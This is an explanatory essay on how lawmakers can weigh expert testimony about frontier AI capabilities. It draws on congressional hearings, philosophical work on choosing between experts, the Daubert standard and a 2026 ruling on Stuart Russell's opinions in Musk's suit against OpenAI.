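# How lawmakers should weigh expert testimony about what frontier AI can do

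## What do lawmakers hear from AI experts, and why is it hard to check?

Lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) rely on outside experts to tell them what those models can do now and will soon be able to do. These experts come from a small circle of executives at the companies that build the models, university researchers, former employees, and a few organisations that test models independently. US federal courts have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges have screened scientific witnesses with the Daubert test, considering whether an expert's claim can be tested, how often such claims turn out wrong, whether peers have reviewed them, and whether the field accepts them. Legislatures have no such test, and whether they could use one depends partly on how legislative testimony works and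 partly on how well their experts' past claims have held up.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has testified both to Congress and in court. He addressed a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control, put the cash value of AI that matches people across the board at $14 quadrillion or more, and listed rules he wanted. Nobody decided in advance which of these opinions the senators could hear. In court, a judge decided which of his opinions the jury could hear. In March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted three of Russell's four opinions and excluded the one about potentially catastrophic risk, in the US District Court for the Northern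 District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). All three witnesses at the Senate hearing had given a version of that warning.

### How testimony reaches lawmakers

Russell's Senate appearance followed the usual pattern described in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Witnesses file written testimony of almost any length at least a day ahead, then give a short oral summary (five minutes is common) and take questions, which committee staff often draft. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony. Five senators attended Russell's hearing in July 2023 and asked questions in seven-minute rounds. House members get five minutes each per witness, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Witnesses at legislative hearings rarely swear an oath, though Russell and his two fellow witnesses did, as is their committee's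 custom. An oath gives some protection against lying but very little against an honest expert's mistakes.

Lawmakers hear a good deal from AI experts outside hearings. Agencies that draft rules invite written comments, and committees sometimes print letters from people who did not testify. Some experts contribute to forums and roundtables. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) went to a Senate AI Forum that December and drew in part on his July testimony. Experts also brief officials privately, which leaves no transcript to check later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the 2023 hearing that his company had briefed a number of US officials on its biology research and that all of them found the results "disquieting".

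Witnesses also differ in what they can know. A company head sees unreleased models and internal test results, but also has the most money at stake. Academics usually work from public models and published papers. A former employee has inside knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly, and a confidentiality agreement may cover part of it. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute, can run their own tests, though generally on models the developer has agreed to let them use.

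In a trial, a judge would screen all of these people's methods, and they would face an opposing expert and cross-examination. A hearing has only partial substitutes for these checks. The committee chair decides whom to invite, but nobody rules on whether a witness's method is sound. At a 2023 hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, praised the panel's views as "objective, fact-based" before any witness had spoken.

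The closest Congress comes to providing an opposing expert is a House rule that lets the minority party call its own witnesses on one hearing day, while the majority controls the scheduling (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The rule gives each party its witnesses, but disagreements about AI do not fall neatly along party lines. The 2023 hearing was warmly bipartisan, and its witnesses mostly agreed with one another. None had come to argue the other side. When Blumenthal asked about threats to elections, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began by agreeing with everything Amodei had said, and Russell then supported them both.

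The most important thing a hearing lacks, compared with a trial, is thorough cross-examination. A trial lawyer has the expert's written report, usually a deposition, and an expert of their own to help find the weak points. A senator has a few minutes to divide among several witnesses. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit documents about two state attorneys general's decisions on OpenAI's restructuring, because nobody from either office would testify and the jury would get a "one-sided presentation" without cross-examination. A company's private briefing to a congressional office has much the same problem. Committees do have better tools than the short question round, since senators can send written questions afterwards and some committees authorise staff to question witnesses.

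A 2026 House roundtable, reported by Newsday, gives a sense of how much detail lawmakers usually hear. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should fund safety research because people need to know more about how the models work. Newsday reported no grounds for his prediction, and the gap in knowledge he described is a reason to doubt that anyone had firm ones.

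### Three kinds of statement

Crane's question was hard to answer partly because it combined things that need different evidence. Testimony does this too. In his 2023 oral statement, for example, Amodei made three kinds of claim in a few sentences.

He began by saying that some steps in making biological weapons require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools at the time could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". This is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do now, under stated conditions. The evidence for it is a test, and a lawmaker would want to know which model Anthropic used, which steps the test covered, who judged the answers, and how a person with only a search engine would have done. Anyone with the model and the questions could repeat the test the next day. The obstacles are practical, mainly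 access to the model and, in this case, the danger of publishing the questions.

Amodei then extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. No experiment available in 2023 could have settled that forecast. Lawmakers could examine the trend behind it, the reasons for expecting the trend to continue, and Amodei's track record, but after that they could only wait. Because "substantial risk" has no number attached, people can still argue long after the date has passed about whether the forecast came true.

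Finally, he said that this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This is a claim about consequences, meaning what happens in the world once the capability exists. It depends on how many people want to mount such an attack, whether they can get materials and work competently in a laboratory, and what governments do to stop them. An uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with AI help than without it, can provide part of the evidence. Knowing how to build AI models gives a witness no special authority on the rest. Russell's $14 quadrillion figure is also a claim about consequences, and it depends more on economics than on computer science. A claim about consequences that includes a date is also a forecast, and needs evidence for both.

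So a careful listener could accept Amodei's capability claim, treat his forecast as uncertain and want to hear from someone else about the consequences. This is difficult in a hearing. In this one, some of the qualifications were lost before Amodei spoke. Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, told the room that several witnesses put the timeline at two years before some of the most severe biological dangers appeared, and that it "may be shorter". Amodei himself then described a risk over two to three years.

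### How a layperson can choose between experts

Philosophers have a literature on this predicament. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, someone with no opinions of their own in a field that they trust enough to use, can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He called statements "esoteric" when a novice has no way of knowing whether they are true, and "exoteric" when a novice can find out. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice might still have:

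- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", which include degrees and other credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Arguments are the least useful of these to a senator. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes learn from how a debate goes, such as when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. But he warned that quickness and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since coached witnesses have both. When the witnesses on a panel agree, as they did in 2023, a senator has no debate to learn from.

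Agreement looks stronger than it is, and Goldman showed why with a little probability. Take a claim H, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts, X and Y, each believe it. The weight of their joint belief as evidence for H is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is how much X's belief alone changes the odds on H, and the right-hand one is how much Y's belief adds. If Y would agree with X just as readily when H is false as when it is true, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose each expert is four times as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. If two experts reached that view independently, their beliefs together multiply the odds on H by 16, but if the second expert only repeats the first, they multiply the odds by 4.

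AI witnesses are probably less independent of one another than their number suggests. Many have worked for the same companies (Amodei used to work at OpenAI), and they tend to read the same benchmark results and extend the same trend lines. Company heads also share commercial interests. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) described AI chief executives as suddenly appearing to agree about regulation in September 2026. Shared interests could produce such agreement whether or not the position was right. It is useful to ask each witness how they came to their view, and in particular whether they ran a test themselves or are passing on someone else's results.

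Credentials are easy to look up, and they separate Bengio and Russell from a confident amateur, but they are poor evidence of whether a person has seen the newest models. Interests are also fairly easy to establish, and a hearing can do this well. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley got Amodei to confirm that press reports of a $300 million Google investment in Anthropic, for a stake of at least 10 percent, were "broadly correct". To show how much funding can matter, Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But in AI, most people with inside access have an interest of some kind, so discounting for it lowers trust in all of them without helping a lawmaker choose between them.

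Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. His example was a statement that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people could not judge it in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. Although Goldman conceded that jurors cannot research a witness's past predictions, a congressional committee can, since it has staff and usually some notice of who will testify. The method works only if the witness has made claims definite enough to check, and one correct yes-or-no answer proves little because it could be luck.

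Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, considered how citizens with a high school education and web access could judge scientific testimony on climate change. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, what she calls epistemic responsibility, and consensus. She ranks expertise on an eight-step scale from laypeople to leaders of the field, with weight rising steeply once a person publishes regularly in peer-reviewed journals. Russell and Bengio rank near the top. A company engineer who ran last month's test and has published nothing ranks much lower, but may be the only one of the three who has seen the result.

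Anderson counts conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents as marks against an expert's honesty. Staff can look for all of these, starting with the disclosures that nongovernmental witnesses make under the House's Truth-in-Testimony rule (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Epistemic responsibility means answering to other experts. People fall short of it when they refuse to share data "for no good reason", when they take a claim to politicians before making the case to their peers, or when they keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to it. Anderson's example of the last failing is someone who denies that transitional fossils exist, hears a paleontologist list the ancestors of the whale, and repeats the denial. A layperson can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist. This test is probably the most usable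 of her criteria for AI, because it only requires reading a witness's old transcripts.

The rule about sharing data is harder to apply to AI. A company that briefs officials on biology results it will not publish in full looks evasive by Anderson's standard, but keeping weapons knowledge private is a good reason to withhold them. Someone with clearance would have to look at the results to tell whether the company is being cautious or evasive. Her advice on consensus is also hard to apply. She writes that laypeople do best to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts agree. Climate scientists had reached agreement, and she cites a 2004 survey of the literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or took for granted human-caused climate change and none rejected it. Experts may not agree about a particular AI model before its developer has replaced it, and a legislator who suspends judgement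 in the meantime is in effect deciding to leave the existing law in place.

A more basic objection to both lists is that using them well takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. Telling whether two test results are independent, or whether a rebuttal answers the point, can require technical knowledge. The objection seems right, but it matters less for a legislature than for a citizen alone with a search engine, because a legislature can hire people who have that knowledge.

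### What Congress knows for itself

Advocates of reform like to cite a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that 81% called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important" and only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. The full table in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* is less bleak, with another 44% somewhat satisfied and 19% dissatisfied to some degree. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that the share of staff who were very satisfied with their access to such expertise rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023. The question covered policy expertise of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

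For AI in particular, the evidence is mostly interviews. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who says congressional staff come to him for help with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Company-sponsored briefings fill the gap. Hammond's organisation trains congressional staff in AI policy, so he has some stake in this account, but lobbying spending is consistent with it. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though the figures for Meta and Google cover much besides AI.

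Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports for committee heads, overseen by a politically balanced board of legislators. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken on part of the work and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" and does not expect such an office to attract people from the cutting edge of AI. But the office could check a witness's past predictions without them.

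## What is the Daubert test, and how has a court applied it to an AI expert?

In March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept one of Stuart Russell's opinions from the jury. Federal trial judges have had this power in its present form only since 1993. Before that, judges faced with an unfamiliar kind of science mostly asked what scientists in the field thought of it.

### From Frye to Daubert

The older approach comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to hear an expert on a lie detector based on blood pressure, because physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted it. "General acceptance" in the relevant field was then the usual test for most of the century. *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) records critics' complaints that a theory can be new without being unreliable, that judges find it hard to tell how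 many scientists in a field accept a theory, and that courts must exclude sound evidence until the field has had time to accept it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialised knowledge would help the jury. The rule did not mention general acceptance, so it was unclear whether the Frye test still applied. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug taken in pregnancy, had caused their babies' birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological studies. The trial judge excluded their opinions because scientists did not generally accept these methods of proving that a drug causes birth defects.

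All nine justices agreed that general acceptance was no longer the only test. A majority also made the trial judge a "gatekeeper". Before the jury hears a scientific expert, the judge must find that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable and that the testimony bears on the case. Under Frye, a judge could leave the question of reliability to the expert's field. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual for federal judges, the judge now has to understand the science well enough to decide. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented from this part, complained that it would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

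To help judges decide, the majority listed the familiar questions about testing, error rates, peer review and acceptance. Alongside the error rate, it mentioned any standards that control how people use a technique. The National Academies chapter lists those standards as a fifth factor, while *Admitting Doubt (2010)*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, combines them with the error rate and counts four. The count matters little because the Court offered the list as a flexible guide that judges could add to or leave aside. The Court treated testing as the key question because it saw science as making hypotheses and trying to prove them false. It valued publication because outside readers catch mistakes, but it recognised that a well-grounded new idea may not have reached a journal yet.

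In a 2021 DNA case, *United States v. Gissantaner*, an appeals court worked through every Daubert factor. Prosecutors wanted to use results from STRmix, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA, in this case from the handle of a gun, points to a particular person. The trial judge excluded the results, but the appeals court disagreed. Scientists had tested the program on mixtures made in a laboratory, and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it. It correctly ruled out people who had not contributed to a sample 99.1% of the time. Forensic laboratories had agreed standards for using such software, and the FBI was among the program's many users. The court could answer every question because the researchers had made the samples themselves, so they knew whose DNA was in each one and could count the program's mistakes.

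### Research done for the courtroom

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, without applying its own factors to the Bendectin experts. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit added another consideration, which was whether experts had based their opinions on research they were doing anyway or had formed them in order to testify. The court treated ordinary research as some assurance of quality because it has to satisfy funders and institutions with no stake in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs' experts had done their research, on whether Bendectin causes birth defects, only for the litigation. No journal had reviewed it and no other scientists had commented on it. The court excluded the experts, saying that it had only their qualifications, conclusions and "assurances of reliability".

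Experts can overcome this problem by explaining exactly how they reached their conclusion and pointing to an objective source, such as a journal article, that supports their method. In 2017 the same appeals court faulted a trial judge for giving the factor too much weight in a case about a rare disease, which few researchers would study unprompted. An AI company that tests its models before releasing them would do well on this factor because the testing is part of its normal business, though it has a financial stake in the results.

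Later courts have added other questions, including whether the expert's field reliably produces the kind of opinion the expert is giving. This could matter a great deal for witnesses on AI, since computer science might be a reliable way to establish what a model did last week but a poor way to predict what society will look like in ten years.

### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the current rule

Two more Supreme Court decisions completed what lawyers call the Daubert trilogy. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts for a man with small cell lung cancer wanted to testify that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had promoted his disease. They cited a study in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different cancer, a result that was not found in adult mice or other species. They also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant link, one did not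 mention PCBs, and the fourth found a link, but in people also exposed to other carcinogens.

The Court agreed with the trial judge that there was too wide an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion. An expert cannot bridge that gap simply by asserting that the conclusion follows, which the Court called *ipse dixit* ("he himself said it"). Justice John Paul Stevens dissented from this part. He thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on all of them together and on an examination of the patient's records. His point is fair, and it applies to AI too, because witnesses on AI often draw on many weak pieces of evidence. But a witness who predicts terrorist attacks from a benchmark score faces the same kind of gap as the experts in *Joiner*, and must explain how the score supports the prediction.

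In Joiner, the Supreme Court also held that appeals courts may reverse these rulings only if the trial judge abused their discretion, so two judges can sometimes rule differently on the same expert and both be upheld.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who are not scientists. A tyre examiner wanted to testify that a defect had caused a blowout. He had invented his own four-part test for ruling out underinflation, and when some of the signs pointed to underinflation, he still concluded that the cause was a defect. The Court upheld his exclusion. It said that judges could apply the Daubert factors to any kind of expert where they fit, to make sure that experts are as rigorous in court as people in their field are in ordinary work. For example, it said a judge can ask whether others in the trade would accept the preparation of a perfume tester who can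 tell 140 scents apart at a sniff. The decision matters for AI because much testimony about the field comes from people whose main qualification is long experience.

Rulemakers wrote these principles into Rule 702 in 2000 and tightened the rule in December 2023. The side calling the expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The expert must also be qualified. Judges do not have to make these findings unless the other side objects.

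The 2023 amendment tried to correct two problems. Many judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data to the jury, although the rule assigns them to the judge. Experts had also been claiming more than their methods could support. The National Academies give the example of a witness who told a jury precisely where a defendant's phone had been, when the technology could only place it within a general area. By contrast, an appeals court approved of a fibre analyst who told the jury that her method could never tie a fibre to one source.

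However, a judge may not exclude an expert's testimony just because it seems wrong. In a 2022 case about a cabin fire, a trial judge excluded an investigator's explanation partly because several eyewitnesses contradicted it. The Ninth Circuit reversed, because choosing between the investigator and the eyewitnesses was the jury's job. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may hear the evidence, and the jury decides weight, which is how much the evidence should count.

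### Russell's four opinions

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million when it was a young nonprofit. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He called Russell as an expert on AI safety, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him. According to Local News Matters, which covered the hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI did not dispute Russell's credentials. It argued that his opinions had too little science behind them and were just his personal views.

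Russell's first two opinions were that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, and that it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society unless people invest in understanding and controlling it. OpenAI objected that neither was relevant because he had offered no opinion on its safety practices. In the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers admitted both. She thought they could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments in pursuit of profit. Few AI researchers would dispute opinions this general, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a precise claim about what a particular model can do.

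The third opinion was that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, despite the risks. OpenAI said that this rested on an anonymous news article and Russell's "say-so", much like the *ipse dixit* complaint in Joiner. The judge rejected this objection for two reasons. First, Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years, worked on safety policy and co-founded an international association for safe AI, and she cited an earlier case in which forty years in an industry had been enough. Second, he had pointed to the huge sums private investors were putting into AI.

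This ruling seems the most open to question. Building and studying AI does not make someone an authority on what drives governments and investors, and Kumho Tire allows a judge to ask how a witness's experience led to the conclusion. The investment figures probably support the opinion more than the fifty years of experience do, and a juror could understand those figures without an expert.

Russell's fourth opinion was that the risks of AI could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. To support it, he cited probabilities in his report that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction. At the hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which would come to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. He said the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's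 lawyers replied that they were not putting a number on the risk, and that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

Experts may rely on second-hand information if others in their field reasonably would, as when a biomedical engineer uses medical studies. But they must apply their own expertise to it, and cannot simply pass on what other people have said. OpenAI argued that Russell had not analysed the probabilities, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own, so nobody in court could vouch for them. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the opinion for this reason and also under Rule 403, which allows a judge to keep out evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

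She did not find that the risk was unreal. Rule 403 can keep out true claims, and her order criticised the opinion to the extent that it relied on "unsupported assertions" of probability. This suggests that a version without the borrowed numbers might have had a better chance. If Russell had offered his own estimate and explained how he reached it, the judge would have faced the much harder question of whether anyone can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction. The DNA researchers in Gissantaner could check their program against known samples, but nobody can check an extinction estimate that way. The ruling leaves open whether such estimates can be reliable, and it does not bind other trial judges.

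Musk's lawyer Steve Molo tried again on 30 April, before Russell took the stand. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he called it ironic to keep "scientifically accepted" risks from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". When Molo said that everyone could die because of AI, she replied, "There are risks, sure", but added that the trial was not about them. These remarks are harder to interpret than her written order. "Credible" suggests that she had formed some view of which risks were serious, but the order does not give such a view as a reason for excluding the fourth opinion.

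Her main concern by then seems to have been relevance. She told the lawyers that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the safety risks of AI, but that this was not it, as Ortutay (2026) also reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. The jury could decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises without knowing how likely AI is to kill everyone, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate AI does need to know that.

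The judge also applied very little of the Daubert test as the Supreme Court described it. She discussed Russell's qualifications, experience and sources, and the relevance and prejudicial effect of his opinions. She mentioned that he had published extensively on AI, but she did not ask whether any of his four opinions was testable, how often opinions like them turn out wrong, or whether his field accepts them. So the order is not a finding that three of his opinions passed a scientific test and one failed it.

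### The damages estimate that the judge doubted

The same order deals with another of Musk's experts, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan. He estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions, and that Musk could therefore be entitled to between $79 billion and $134 billion. He got the percentage from four things:

- Musk's share of the money that OpenAI had received before he left in 2018
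- the ownership stake proposed for him in a plan that the founders drew up in 2017
- his current stake in his own AI company, xAI
- the help he gave OpenAI other than money

At the March hearing, Gonzalez Rogers said she found this "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* quotes her as saying that jurors would understand that the expert was "pulling these numbers out of the air". She still allowed him to testify before the jury.

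She wrote in her order that she had to decide whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, regardless of whether she agreed with the result. Wazzan had explained why each of the four factors was relevant and how he combined them, had cited financial literature, and had funded start-ups himself. OpenAI and Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, complained that he had used no accepted method. She replied that valuing Silicon Valley start-ups is unusual and that the facts of the case were fairly new. They also complained that he had cherry-picked factors, and she said that this affected the weight of his testimony, not its admissibility.

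Some of her reasoning fits poorly with the 2023 amendment, which was meant to stop judges from passing doubts about an expert's data on to juries. Gonzalez Rogers did follow the required order, finding the method adequate before she considered how much weight the testimony deserved. But a stricter judge could have asked why those four factors produced 50 to 75 percent and not, say, 20 to 40. Practical concerns may also have influenced her. She observed at the hearing that without Wazzan, Musk would have no evidence of damages and the trial would be over. She also expected the jury's figure to be only advisory, which limited the harm a bad estimate could do.

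The jury heard a number that the judge doubted but not the extinction numbers, mostly because Wazzan stood behind his figure and could be questioned on how he got it. His figure was also less likely to frighten jurors. These reasons have little to do with which estimate was closer to the truth.

Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert on the technology itself. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), he told the jury about cybersecurity threats, AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers, and a winner-take-all race that he said was in "tension" with safety. OpenAI's lawyers used cross-examination to narrow the testimony's relevance to the legal claims. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on 18 May, as Bennett and Holmes reported for PBS. The jury therefore never had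 to decide how much weight to give Russell's testimony. Musk said he would appeal.

### How well judges use the factors

Gonzalez Rogers was not unusual in making little use of the factors. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in 1991 and 1998 and received 335 and 303 usable replies. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) reports that judges in 1998 had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 41% of their most recent civil trials with experts, up from 25% in 1991. The real increase may have been larger, because the survey left out cases in which the judge had excluded every expert.

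But the reasons that judges gave were mostly old ones:

| Reason for excluding or limiting testimony, 1998 | Share of cases with an exclusion or limit |
|---|---|
| Not relevant | 47% |
| Witness not qualified | 42% |
| Would not help the judge or jury | 40% |
| Unreliable principles or methods | 18% |
| Not generally accepted, not peer reviewed, or not tested enough | under 8% |
| Theory not falsifiable, or error rate unknown or too high | under 2% |

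One likely explanation is that many judges did not understand the newer factors. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges, 71% of those they approached for the first part. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the test that Daubert had demoted. These figures are 25 years old, and they may understate how well judges understand the factors in real cases, where they can learn from both sides' briefs. The difficulty with error rates seems to have lasted, though, since *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) describes earlier research as showing that judges struggle with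 that factor and use it less than the others.

Some judges do ask experts about their error rates. Skene (2019), in *Up to the courts*, retells a story from Judge Jed Rakoff of New York about a firearms examiner who came before him in 2008, ready to testify that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun found under the defendant's bed. Rakoff asked for his error rate, and the examiner said, "Zero." No method that depends on human judgement has an error rate of zero, so the answer showed that the examiner had not measured his. A more recent national survey, CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), found that judges still underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, though much less than lawyers and the general public do. Judges who reported more training also reported excluding more evidence. Training may have caused this, but judges who already took gatekeeping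 seriously may also have sought more training.

It is less clear whether the choice of test makes much difference. State courts can choose their own rule, and many kept Frye. A defendant from another state can often move a case into federal court, where Daubert always applies. If defendants think Daubert keeps out more of the other side's experts, they should move cases out of Frye state courts more often than out of Daubert ones. Cheng and Yoon tested this by comparing the share of tort cases that defendants moved in 16 states between 1994 and 2000. Adopting Daubert changed that share by about five thousandths of a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

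They took this as strong support for the view that the choice of test makes no practical difference. That seems too strong. Their range of uncertainty runs from about −0.18 to +0.17 percentage points, and in Connecticut, one of the states that switched, defendants moved only about 0.3% of cases, so they could have missed an effect half that size. Other researchers later reworked this kind of data and concluded that adopting Daubert does change the rate at which defendants move cases.

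Studies of court decisions suggest that Daubert made a small difference, at least in criminal cases. Cheng and Yoon cite Jennifer Groscup and colleagues, who read 693 federal and state criminal appeals from 1988 to 1999 and found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts after Daubert. Courts discussed reliability at greater length but said little about the new factors. Cheng and Yoon also cite Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who read 399 federal trial-court opinions and found that judges had become more careful about reliability, while general acceptance still played a critical part in their decisions. Daubert probably made judges examine experts more closely without much changing the criteria they apply.

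Judges and lawyers were more enthusiastic about a simpler tool, the written report that federal rules require each side's experts to file before trial. It must set out all the expert's opinions, the reasons for them and the information the expert considered. Krafka and colleagues found that, among those with experience of these reports, 83% of judges and 76% of lawyers thought they led to better-informed questioning of experts. But of the lawyers who received a report from the other side, 44% said that it left out some of the expert's opinions, and 30% said that it did not reveal what the opinions were based on.

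## Can a test made for courts be used in making laws and rules?

The Supreme Court wrote the Daubert factors for trials, which mostly concern things that have already happened, while laws and rules mostly concern things that might happen. For more than twenty years, US lawyers have debated whether the test can be used outside trials. This debate, known as "regulatory Daubert", is about federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which write detailed rules under powers that Congress gives them. Legislatures are even less like courts than agencies are, and some of the arguments apply differently to them.

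### The case for regulatory Daubert

In *Regulatory Daubert* (2003), Raul and Dwyer, a partner and a consultant at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that judges reviewing an agency's rules should examine the science behind them much as a trial judge examines an expert's methods. Their main argument was that an EPA rule can cost billions of dollars and protect millions of people, while a lawsuit affects only a few, so the science behind the rule should be at least as good as the science in a lawsuit. They also gave examples of poor agency science. In one, EPA classed a chemical as a high-risk air pollutant by using a model of how gases spread, although the chemical was a solid at the temperatures in question.

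Under their proposal, a judge would ask whether the agency used reliable methods and relevant evidence, disclosed its assumptions and uncertainties, considered every important factor, and reached a conclusion the evidence supports. If so, the judge should defer to the agency.

Most of what Raul and Dwyer proposed was already law. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court faulted a safety agency for scrapping a requirement for passive restraints in new cars without considering an obvious alternative. It told agencies to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Raul and Dwyer took the overlap as a sign that Daubert would fit. But the overlap also means that Daubert would add little except a closer look at methods, and their questions do not mention testing, error rates, peer review or general acceptance, which Daubert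 uses to judge methods.

Courts have shown little interest in applying Daubert to agencies. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to do so, calling the idea intrusive and unnecessary, though it conceded that the change might lead agencies to document their scientific decisions better. A Texas trial court also refused in 1998. The lawyers had not properly developed the argument in either case. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, has published a middle position from Judge Richard Posner, who said that the rules of evidence do not bind agencies but that "the spirit of Daubert does apply to administrative proceedings".

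### What happened when Congress tried something similar

Congress enacted a rough version of regulatory Daubert, the Information Quality Act, as a rider to a spending bill, apparently without most members knowing it was there. The Act lets anyone ask an agency to correct or withdraw information they consider unreliable. Wagner (2004), in *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act*, looked at the early petitions, which reached EPA about once a month, and thought they closely resembled Daubert motions.

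In one of them, makers and users of the weedkiller atrazine asked EPA to exclude new studies of its hormonal effects because EPA had not yet approved an official test for them. They presented this as a complaint about unreliable science, but whether to wait for an official test before acting on a possible danger is a policy decision, and Congress had told EPA to lean towards caution. In another, lawyers defending asbestos companies asked EPA to withdraw its 1986 pamphlet for car mechanics after they had failed to keep it out of court under Daubert.

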